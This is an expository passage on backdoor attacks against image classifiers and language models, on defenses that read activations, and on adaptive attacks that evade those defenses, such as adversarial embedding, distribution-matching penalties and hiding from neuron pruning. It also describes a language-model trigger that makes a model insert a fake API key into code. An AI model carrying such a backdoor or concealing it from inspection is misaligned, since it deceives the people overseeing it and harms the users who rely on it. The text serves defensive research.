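# Adaptive backdoor attacks against representation-level defenses, and what they imply for directional ablation

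## What is a backdoor, and how do defenders look for one inside a model?

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a phrase or a less obvious feature. The model works normally without the trigger, so the usual check, measuring its accuracy on test examples, doesn't reveal the backdoor. People are at risk when they download a finished model, pay someone else to train one, or train on data gathered from strangers.

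Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave an early demonstration of a backdoor that researchers still use as a baseline. They trained a detector of US traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector did so for about 90% of the stop signs with the square. On unaltered signs, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

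In the version that later work mostly uses, a small patch makes the model assign any picture to one class chosen by the attacker, the target class. The attacker pastes the patch onto some training images and relabels them as the target class, and a model trained on them learns to associate the patch with that class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 150 poisoned images in the training set, the model classified 99.9% of patched pictures as the target class. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a model trained without poisoned images.

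Language models can carry the same kind of switch. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) trained small chat models to insert one fixed line into the code they write when the phrase "Current year: 2027." comes before a programming request. The line assigns a made-up API key, a kind of password that a program uses to identify itself to an online service. The models write ordinary code when the phrase is absent, and they answer other questions normally even when it is present. The inserted line is the target behavior, which some authors call the payload. It is what the attacker wants to happen when the trigger appears.

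Researchers measure a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and a competent attacker keeps it about the same because a drop would alert the owner. Chat prompts rarely have a single right answer, so for language models researchers replace clean accuracy with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

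ASR is hard to interpret without a third figure, the rate at which the target behavior occurs when the trigger is absent. Across six backdoors that Kim and colleagues planted in Google's Gemma-3-4B, including the code one, the target response followed 99.5% of triggered prompts and 1.25% of untriggered ones, so the trigger controlled the behavior almost completely. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoors in language models, tested triggers meant to make chat models comply with harmful requests. On Mistral-7B the average ASR was 89%, but the unmodified model already scored 83% on the same measure, so the attack added little. On Llama-2-13B-Chat the ASR was 90%, compared with about 10% when the trigger was absent, so the trigger clearly caused most of the compliance.

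### Activations, layers and the residual stream

To look for a backdoor inside a model, a defender needs something to look at. A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds some constants and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers that layer $i$ receives, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer's weights and constants, and $a_i$ is the list it passes to the next layer. The numbers in $a_i$ are the layer's activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. An image classifier's last layer turns the final activations into a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

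The backdoor is therefore stored in the weights, but its effect is visible in the activations. In one of their sign detectors, Gu and colleagues averaged a late layer's activations over clean images and over images with the trigger, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference showed three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present (a neuron is one position in the list of activations).

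Modern language models are transformers, and their layers are connected in a slightly different way. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

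The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a small ordinary network) works on each token separately. The running total $h$ is the residual stream, which every layer adds to and every later layer can read from. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers place particular features in small subspaces of the stream, where later layers read them.

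Everything in the stream is a sum, so we can measure how much of a vector lies along a given direction. A direction is a vector $w$ with as many entries as $h$, scaled to length one. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, $w \cdot h$, the component of the activation along that direction.

### When two groups of activations are separable

Suppose a defender records the activations for a hundred clean inputs and a hundred triggered ones. The two groups are linearly separable if there is a direction $w$ and a threshold $c$ such that $w \cdot h$ is above $c$ for every activation $h$ in one group and below $c$ for every activation in the other. In two dimensions, this means a straight line can separate them. In a few thousand dimensions, the line becomes a flat surface called a hyperplane. If one group forms a ring around the other, they are not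 linearly separable, even though they are easy to tell apart on a plot.

With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred examples, a separating hyperplane nearly always exists, even between two groups chosen at random. A boundary is therefore evidence of a real difference only if it also separates examples that weren't used to find it.

Finding the boundary also requires labels that show which inputs carry the trigger. A defender with a suspicious dataset does not have these labels, and has to assume that triggered and clean inputs form distinguishable groups in activation space. Qi and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption. Two of the best-known defenses, activation clustering and spectral signatures, depend on it. Both are representation-level defenses, a wider family of methods that use a model's activations to detect or remove a backdoor.

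### What the attacker controls

The weaker of the two usual attackers can only contribute training data. Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls a small part of the training set and that the victim trains a model from scratch on the full set. Kim and colleagues assume nearly the same for language models. Their attacker adds poisoned examples but cannot see or change the rest of the data or control the training process. Such an attacker can influence the model's activations only through the choice of examples.

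The stronger attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who specifies a network and outsources its training. The trainer can produce the weights in any way, even by hand, as long as the network has the agreed structure and reaches the agreed accuracy on test data the trainer never sees. Someone who uploads a backdoored model to a public repository such as Hugging Face has much the same freedom.

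This difference matters a great deal for defenses that read activations, because an attacker who runs training can change the measure of error that training minimizes. Besides rewarding the right answer on clean inputs and the target behavior on triggered ones, the measure can penalize any difference between the activations of the two. Qi and colleagues note that several earlier attacks on image classifiers did this, but that nobody had yet shown that an attacker who controls only the data could suppress the difference. The significance of an attack that beats a defense therefore depends on whether the attacker controlled training or only the data. Li and colleagues rate data poisoning as the most practical way to put a backdoor in a language model, ahead of editing weights or tampering with internal states, because it requires access only to training data.

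### What the defender is trying to do

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 published defenses and found that nearly 60% start from a finished model, while a third act during training. The defenses also differ in their aims, three of which recur in work on activations.

To clean a dataset, a defender usually trains a throwaway model on the suspect data, records its activations, discards the examples that look poisoned and trains again on the rest. Removing most of the poisoned examples may not be enough. In one test by Qi and colleagues, a defense removed 63% of the poisoned images, and the retrained model still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96%.

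Defenders can also flag triggered inputs at run time, deciding quickly whether each input is suspicious as it arrives. The backdoor can stay in the model, provided that the defense flags every input that triggers it and does not flag too many others.

The remaining task is to remove the backdoor from the finished model, and here the defender may have no access to the training data at all. Kim and colleagues put the goal in two conditions. Write $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the responses that the backdoored model gives to a prompt $x$, $p_{\theta'}$ for those of the repaired model, and $\tau(x)$ for the same prompt with the trigger added. Then the repair should achieve

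$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

The repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and should answer all other prompts as it did before the repair. The second requirement rules out removing the backdoor by damaging the model until nothing works.

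Ordinary retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their US sign detector on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained detector was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the old trigger. This was a mild test because the earlier layers were unchanged. Li and colleagues cite a harder test at Anthropic, in which backdoors in language models persisted through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard methods of safety training.

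The three tasks also differ in what the defender knows. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger and can write prompts with and without it. A person cleaning a dataset does not know which examples contain the trigger. An attack can therefore leave no visible cluster for that person to find, even when a comparison of labeled examples would show a clear difference. Evidence that an attack defeats clustering therefore does not show whether it would defeat removal.

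### Attackers who know the defense

All of this assumes an attacker who planted the backdoor without considering that someone might look for it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it has to evade. In the standard definition, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker starts after the defense is completely specified, uses that knowledge, and is limited only by the threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

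The definition comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model. Researchers in that field found that defenses tested only against existing attacks tend to fail soon after publication. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) base their advice on Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic rule that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the system works. A defender may keep a secret, as cryptographers keep keys, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. The defense method can't serve as that secret, because methods get published and leak. Carlini and colleagues add that adversarial testing is useful even where no enemy exists, because random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion tries from one that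 never fails, while a determined adversary can.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines thirteen published defenses, states that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard." It adds that an attack that exploits knowledge of the defense should nearly always do much better than one that ignores it. If the two perform alike, a badly designed adaptive attack is a more likely explanation than a strong defense.

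In a backdoor attack, the attacker must first commit to the poisoned data or the finished weights, and the defender then examines a model that the attacker can no longer change. This gives the defender some advantage, because a method invented next year can be applied to a model released today. The advantage doesn't extend to methods already published, which an attacker can read about and prepare for.

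Backdoor researchers don't consistently consider attackers who adapt to their defenses. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the defenses surveyed, with 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. They also write in their introduction that such tests almost never happen, so the 58% presumably includes some superficial ones. A few researchers do attack their own work. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built a method that recovers triggers from a language model's weights, then showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

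Directional ablation removes the component of a model's activations along a chosen direction. It became prominent when *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) used it to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. Kim and colleagues used a permanent form of it against backdoors, but they say their experiments do not cover attacks designed to evade this kind of removal. Whether ablation works against such attacks depends on whether the attacker can erase or disguise the difference between triggered and clean activations, and on whether the backdoor stops working once a defender has found and deleted that difference.

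## Why do ordinary backdoors stand out in a model's activations?

An ordinary attacker doesn't try to control where triggered images end up in activation space. In the trained model, they tend to lie apart from the rest of the target class. Two groups reported this separation in November 2018, and each used it to develop a method for cleaning datasets.

Both methods work on one class at a time. Suppose the attacker has added truck images with a trigger and labeled them as deer. The "deer" class then contains thousands of real deer and a few hundred trucks. The defender doesn't know which class is the target, but can sort the images by label and look for a class that seems to be a mixture.

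### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored model can give two images the same label for different reasons. It classifies a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but it gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the stop sign's features and the sticker together. The two images should therefore produce different activations.

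Activation clustering uses the throwaway model's activations at the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. It compresses each activation vector to ten numbers, because distances in very high dimensions are a poor guide to which points belong together. Chen and colleagues did this with independent component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of statistically independent signals. The k-means algorithm then divides each class into two clusters. It places two centers, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

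k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to judge them. Size is the quickest guide. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while image classes that were 15% poison split 85/15. A slower check is to retrain the model without a suspect cluster and see how the new model classifies the images in it. Real members of the class mostly get their own label back, and poisoned images mostly go to the class they came from. Chen and colleagues found this check the most reliable.

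The defender can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how well a division into clusters fits the data. For a single point, let $a$ be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A point that is on average 2 units from its own cluster and 3 units from the other scores 1/3. Scores near 1 mean tight clusters that are far apart, a score of 0 means the point is on the border between them, and a negative score means it is closer to the other cluster. A clustering's score is the average of its points' scores. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 in these tests and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.

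On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method correctly classified 99.97% of images as poisoned or clean. It made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on movie reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether k-means would separate the digits from each other and miss the poison. The method still found the poison with about 99.9% accuracy.

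The poison made up at least 10% of the target class in all these tests. A smaller share is harder to isolate with k-means, which is designed to minimize the total squared distance between points and their cluster centers. When there is little poison, splitting the large clean group in two can reduce that total more than separating out the poison.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in activation space along which the poisoned images stick out. Write $R(x_i)$ for the activation of image $x_i$ at a late layer. For each class, the defender takes these steps:

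1. Compute the average activation $\hat{R}$ of the class and subtract it from every activation.
2. Stack the centered activations into a matrix and find its top singular vector $v$. This is the direction, scaled to length one, along which the class varies most.
3. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$. Squaring makes the score large at either end of $v$, since the poison could be at either.
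4. Discard the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the defender believes the attacker could have added.

Since the target class is unknown, every class loses the same number of images.

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average activations of the clean and the poisoned images in the class, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share (less than half), and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

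$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold along $v$ separates the groups almost completely. Less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images score above it, and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones score below it.

The reason is visible in the covariance matrix, which records how much the class varies in each direction. Writing $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$, and $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ for the covariances of the two groups, the covariance of the mixed class is

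$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The first two terms together contribute a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The last term comes from the gap between the groups and is largest along $\Delta$, where it equals $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. When this value is several times $\sigma^2$, the direction of greatest variance lies near $\Delta$. Under the condition above, it is within about 35 degrees of $\Delta$.

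The required gap grows as the poisoned share of the class shrinks, from 7.7$\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned to 11$\sigma$ at 5% and 24$\sigma$ at 1%. In practice, a smaller gap can be enough. Measurements published by Tran and colleagues allow a rough check for one attack, in which cars were labeled as cats. Assuming 500 poisoned images, the squared gap was about half of what the condition requires, yet the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images.

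Their main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The ASR was between 74% and nearly 100% before cleaning. At most 57 poisoned images survived the removal step, and the retrained models assigned triggered images to the target class about as often as a model trained without poisoned images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code.

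### SPECTRE and SCAn

The spectral method fails when the direction of greatest variance is unrelated to the poison. Real deer differ from each other in many ways, and some of those differences can be larger than the gap between deer and poisoned trucks. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this failure with a trigger that altered a single pixel. With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed the backdoor. With 250, cleaning lowered the ASR only from 89% to 88%. With 125, cleaning raised it from 63% to 83%, because the method removed real deer and kept the poisoned trucks.

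SPECTRE deals with this by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that the clean images vary equally in every direction. A gap hidden in a low-variance direction then becomes conspicuous. Whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. An ordinary estimate includes the poison, so whitening with it shrinks the direction that separates the two groups. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, designed to stay accurate when a small part of the data is corrupt. In the attack with 125 poisoned images, the full method found 124 of them. With the ordinary covariance it found 51, and without whitening it found none.

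SPECTRE scores each whitened image with a weighted average over directions, giving more weight to directions with more remaining variance. This is a compromise between using only the top direction and weighting all directions equally, each of which failed in some tests. SPECTRE then takes the class with the highest average score as its estimate of the target class and removes images only from that class. The robust estimator's mathematical guarantee holds only for bell-shaped data and requires far more images than CIFAR-10 has, so the evidence for SPECTRE is experimental.

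In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compare classes with one another using a method called SCAn. It treats each activation as a sum, $r = \mu_t + e$, where $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$ and $e$ is variation such as lighting or pose. They assume this variation follows the same distribution in every class, and estimate it from a small set of trusted images. SCAn then tests whether one center or two better explain the activations in each class, and flags any class for which two fit unusually well compared with the other classes. In one test, trusted images amounting to 0.3% of the dataset were enough.

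Tang and colleagues built SCAn to detect their own attack, TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one source class. The model therefore has to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger, which makes the activations of poisoned and clean images harder to separate. They tested SCAn and activation clustering on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, with each method tuned to catch 95% of the poisoned classes. Activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, and SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15%.

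### Six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues ran all four defenses against six existing attacks, each with 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class. BadNet uses the familiar patch. Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image. ISSBA and Dynamic compute a different trigger for every image. CL (clean label) puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class, so it needs no false labels. TaCT is the source-specific attack. The table gives the ASR without any defense, the percentage of poisoned images that each defense removed, and the silhouette score, averaged over three training runs.

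| Attack | ASR | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.47 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 0.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.26 |
| ISSBA | 95.3 | 0.0 | 63.5 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 0.39 |
| Dynamic | 97.5 | 30.6 | 87.8 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 0.44 |
| CL | 93.6 | 33.3 | 94.4 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 0.40 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 33.1 | 62.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.29 |

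SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison every time, and no retrained model had an ASR above 8%. Activation clustering worked reliably only against BadNet, the kind of attack it was first tested on. It found none of the poisoned images from Blend or ISSBA, although nobody had designed either attack to evade it. Its three results near one third probably mean that it caught almost everything in one training run and nothing in the other two. Clustering failed partly because there were so few poisoned images. With 300 of them, it removed 85% of the Blend images but still none of the ISSBA ones.

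Partial removal had very uneven effects. Spectral signatures removed 88% of the Dynamic images, but the retrained model's attack success rate (ASR) was still 72%. For ISSBA, removing 64% of the images lowered the ASR to 1%.

Qi and colleagues computed the silhouette scores from the true division into poisoned and clean images, which a real defender would not have. By a common rule of thumb, scores between 0.25 and 0.5 indicate weak clusters, so even BadNet's poisoned images are not well separated from the clean ones. SPECTRE found nearly all the Blend images although their score was 0.26. This is possible because the silhouette score depends on distance in all directions at once. If two groups differ along one direction and overlap in dozens of others, the score can be close to zero even when a threshold along that one direction separates them. A low silhouette score is therefore weak evidence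 that an attacker has hidden a backdoor from a defender who can find that direction.

The separation is less dependable outside CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed all the BadNet images but none of the Blend, Dynamic or TaCT images, possibly because it picked the wrong class to clean. Spectral signatures removed between 71% and 98% of the poisoned images in those three attacks, but also discarded about 18% of the clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that show no visible trigger. Even when given the correct class to search, the spectral method found none of the 100 poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested. The paper attributes this to a lack of separation between the poisoned images and the target class.

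How clearly a backdoor stands out also depends on the layer. For a patch attack in which the trigger moves every class to a different one, *FLARE* (2024) found that poisoned and clean samples were distinct in shallow and middle layers but less so in the deeper layers that most defenses use. For a similar attack that slightly warps the image, most layers showed no clear separation. That finding comes from two-dimensional plots, which can hide a difference along a single direction.

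### Why training separates the two groups

Training must amplify the difference between poisoned and clean images, because most of the separation isn't present in the images themselves. Tran and colleagues tried their method on raw pixels and could not detect the poison. When Chen and colleagues clustered raw digit images, they sorted only 58.6% correctly, compared with 99.97% when they clustered activations. Qi and colleagues discuss two possible reasons for this amplification, which they call heuristic.

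One reason is that the trigger has to outweigh the rest of the image. A truck with a patch still has the features the model has learned to recognize as a truck, so the model will label it a deer only if the trigger signal is strong enough to outweigh them all. Only the poisoned images contain that signal, so it moves their activations away from those of real deer. Qi and colleagues trace this idea to Tran and colleagues, who argued that training will strengthen any signal that predicts the label well.

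The other reason is that the model learns the trigger as a shortcut. The patch alone predicts the label, so the model can fit the poisoned images with a rule that ignores the rest of each one. Recognizing deer and recognizing the patch become unrelated tasks, and training doesn't reward the model for representing clean deer images and poisoned images alike.

An experiment by Tang and colleagues is relevant to both explanations. They put a trigger on 200 traffic signs, all from one class, and trained a model on the poisoned data. They then pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, and the model assigned 98.7% of these to the target class. The trigger was sufficient by itself, as the shortcut explanation predicts. But on real signs from all the classes, the same trigger succeeded only 54.6% of the time, because its signal was often too weak to override the features of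 signs the model had never seen poisoned. When the poison came from ten classes, the success rate on real signs rose to 95.8%. This suggests that models learn the shortcut easily, and that the overpowering signal develops when the training data require it.

Chen and colleagues had proposed a simpler account, in which poisoned truck images stand apart from deer images largely because they show trucks. The model still has to tell ordinary trucks from ordinary deer, so it keeps computing truck features whether or not a patch is present. In their plots, the poisoned activations did lie close to clean ones from the source classes. This account can't explain every case, because the poisoned images in the CL attack really belong to the target class and still stand out. It can be true alongside the other two accounts, since a poisoned image's activation may contain both the features of its original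 class and a contribution from the trigger.

These accounts imply that an attacker should be able to bring the groups closer together by weakening the trigger's signal or tying it to the content of the picture, and Qi and colleagues designed their Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks to do both. The mixture of causes also complicates things for a defender who wants to delete a direction. The gap between poisoned trucks and real deer includes the difference between trucks and deer, so the direction that spectral signatures find partly reflects that difference too. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem and isolates a single trigger direction by comparing the same images with and without the trigger, but a defender can only do this if they already know the trigger.

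## How have attackers on image classifiers made that difference disappear?

An attacker who controls training has the simpler task, because they can directly penalize differences between clean and triggered activations. The hard part is choosing a penalty that covers every difference a defender might look for.

### A second network in place of the defender

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) uses a second network to find differences between clean and triggered images. In this method, called adversarial embedding, a small discriminator network is attached to a late layer of the classifier. It receives only that layer's activations and learns to tell whether they came from a clean or a triggered image. At the same time, the classifier learns both to label images and to produce activations that the discriminator can't tell apart.

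Write $H(x)$ for the activation of image $x$ at that layer, $f(x)$ for the classifier's output and $D(H(x))$ for the discriminator's guess. Let $B(x)$ be 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The discriminator minimizes its own error, $\mathcal{L}_D(D(H(x)), B(x))$, while the classifier minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)), B(x)\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification error, where the label $y$ of a triggered image is the target class. The second term is subtracted, so the classifier's loss is lower when the discriminator does worse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to the classification error. Whenever the discriminator finds a feature that distinguishes triggered images from clean ones, training changes the classifier's weights to suppress it, and the discriminator has to find another. If the discriminator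 ends up no better than guessing, the layer contains no difference that a network of its kind can learn to detect. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which statistic the defender will compute.

If the model labels a truck as a truck and the same truck with the trigger as a deer, no such penalty can make the two activations the same, because the later layers receive only $H(x)$. A defender who knows the trigger can therefore still compare each image with and without it. But the penalty can remove the difference between triggered trucks and real deer, which is what a person cleaning a dataset has to find.

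Tan and Shokri tested the method with a small white square as the trigger, on two networks (DenseNet and VGG) and two datasets. They scored activation clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the true split between clean and poisoned images and about 0 when they match no better than chance. They then discarded the cluster with more poison, retrained on the rest and measured the attack success rate (ASR). They also retrained after filtering with spectral signatures.

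| Network and dataset | Rand index, ordinary backdoor | Rand index, adversarial embedding | ASR after clustering (%) | ASR after spectral signatures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 76.4 | 97.3 |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 | 74.3 | 90.3 |

The last two columns are for adversarial embedding. For the ordinary backdoor, both defenses left an ASR of at most 1.9%. Spectral signatures removed about 98% or more of the ordinary poison, but left 47% to 69% of the poison in place when the attacker used adversarial embedding. Adversarial embedding hid the poison better in some cases than in others. On VGG with traffic signs, the clusters still matched the true division fairly well, and the backdoor survived because the discarded cluster didn't contain enough of the poison.

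### Hiding from a defense that deletes neurons

Tan and Shokri also attacked a removal method, the pruning step of Neural Cleanse, and this test is closer to directional ablation. Neural Cleanse first reconstructs the trigger. For each neuron in a layer, the pruning step then computes the difference between the mean activation on clean images and the mean activation on triggered ones. It deletes neurons in order of that difference until the backdoor stops working.

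Even against ordinary backdoors, the pruning worked in only two of the four combinations of network and dataset. In the other two, accuracy collapsed before the backdoor stopped working. On DenseNet with traffic signs, where the pruning worked well, it removed the backdoor completely but lowered accuracy by about 8%.

To defeat pruning, Tan and Shokri identified the neurons it would delete and trained the model to carry the same signals through them at a tiny fraction of the strength. This shrinks the gap between each neuron's averages by the same fraction, so the neurons drop down the pruning list. The backdoor still works because later layers can amplify the weak signals. Pruning this model deleted neurons that mattered for ordinary images. Accuracy fell sharply and the ASR rose. A large gap between averages is therefore an unreliable sign that the backdoor depends on a neuron, at least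 when the attacker knows the defender will look for that gap.

The discriminator version, which doesn't target any particular defense, protected the backdoor less well against pruning. On VGG with CIFAR-10, pruning eventually removed the backdoor, but by then the model's accuracy was 20%, where guessing would give 10%. This protection also took more than thirty times as much training as hiding from the two dataset filters.

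### Whose model does the defender examine?

In the dataset-cleaning tests, the defender read activations from the model that the attacker had trained. But a defender who holds the dataset could instead train a throwaway model on it in the ordinary way, as the inventors of both filters intended. That training would not include the attacker's extra term, so the defender would face the ordinary backdoor, for which clustering was almost perfect.

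A recent test supports this. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defense that sends the features of poisoned and clean images through different branches of the network during training. The paper tests it against an attack whose training objective favors similar features for poisoned and clean images. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 80.8% to 1.9%. The paper's explanation is that concealment produced by a special training objective doesn't carry over well to a model trained without that objective. However, the attack was not especially good, since the undefended model's accuracy on clean images was only 75.6%, compared with 90.0% for the defended model.

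Adversarial embedding therefore mainly threatens people who receive a finished model and have to work with its activations, for instance to flag suspicious inputs as they arrive. They have no ordinary model to compare theirs with.

### Matching whole distributions

Later attackers replaced the discriminator with a formula for the distance between two groups of activations. Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one group must move to turn it into the other. This is hard to compute in many dimensions but easy on a line, where one can sort both groups and pair their points in order. They therefore projected the activations onto one direction for each class score and combined the distances along those directions. They also trained the trigger, as faint noise that varies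 from image to image. On the same networks and datasets that Tan and Shokri had used, the Rand index was between 0.0002 and 0.101, and the ASR was above 99%. With ten classes, this penalty compares the groups along ten directions in a layer that may have 512 dimensions, so it doesn't directly discourage differences along the others.

Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, used another distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a function $k$ that measures how similar two activations are. For a group of clean activations $x$ and a group of triggered ones $z$,

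$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x, x')} + \overline{k(z, z')} - 2\,\overline{k(x, z)},$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs. The value is near zero when activations are as similar across the groups as they are within them. If $k$ is simply the dot product, the formula reduces to $\|\mu_x - \mu_z\|^2$, the squared length of the difference in means. A penalty of that form removes the difference in means and nothing else. Other choices of $k$, such as a bell-shaped function of distance, also register differences in spread and shape. Xia and colleagues tried both kinds. The dot product was enough to make detection much worse, but the bell-shaped functions hid the backdoor better, so the defenses had evidently been using more than the difference in means.

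They also compared triggered and clean images at three layers of the network. In ordinary backdoored models, the two differed at all three. In about 70% of cases, the triggered images were further from the clean images of the target class than the nearest other class was, on all three of their distance measures. If an attacker applies the penalty only at the last hidden layer, as Tan and Shokri did, and also Doan and colleagues, a defender can still detect the difference at earlier layers. Xia and colleagues trained models this way and ran activation clustering on the earliest of the three layers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are triggered with the share of triggered images that are flagged, was still 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The difference at that layer was slightly larger than in a model trained without the penalty.

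Applying the penalty at all three layers lowered the F1 score of activation clustering from between 0.98 and 1.00 to between 0.55 and 0.65. Flagging every image would have scored 0.67, since the test used equal numbers of clean and triggered images. The penalty barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, which went from 90.7% to 90.2%, or the ASR, which went from 99.3% to 99.2%. Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct patch triggers from these models, because its search for a small image change that forces one label doesn't depend on how the activations are distributed.

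Two attacks from 2022 use faint triggers and also try to hide them in the model's activations. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong et al., 2022) changed less than 1% of an image's pixels and forced the features of triggered images to mix with those of clean ones. *DEFEAT* (Zhao et al., 2022) criticized earlier attackers for making triggers invisible in the image while ignoring how abnormal they look inside the model.

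### An attacker who supplies only data

An attacker who can only contribute training images cannot add a penalty to the training loss. In a first attempt at this problem, Xia and colleagues designed a trigger that, in a clean model, both forced the target label and kept the activations close to normal. They then poisoned a dataset with the trigger and trained a new model on it in the usual way. The new model fit the poisoned images in a different way, which was easier to learn and easier to detect. They concluded that hiding a backdoor through data alone should be possible but was not easy.

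Qi and colleagues instead designed the poisoned data so that a conspicuous solution fits them poorly. Their attacks have two ingredients.

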